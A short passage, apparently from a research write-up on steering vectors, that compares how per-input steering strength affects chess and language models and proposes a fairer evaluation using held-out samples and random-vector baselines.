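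In chess, a fixed strength already worked well, and choosing the best strength for each input in hindsight removed most of the remaining failures without changing the direction. Language models started with far more failures, and a sizable share remained even with methods that change the direction or behave like small trained networks. A poor choice among the strengths tested can't explain the reversals, because if a vector pushes the wrong way, any positive multiple of it does too, unless the effect changes sign at a different strength. This suggests that chess deletions mostly need the right strength, while many language targets also need different directions for different inputs.

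Choosing each input's strength after seeing the results can inflate scores in both chess and free text, though not equally. A chess program checks legality without error, so only lucky samples can inflate the score, while in free text a lenient judge can inflate it too. A fairer test would choose each input's strength on one set of samples, score it on fresh ones, and repeat the whole search with random vectors of the same length. Only success beyond what the random vectors achieve would count as evidence that the direction was right.
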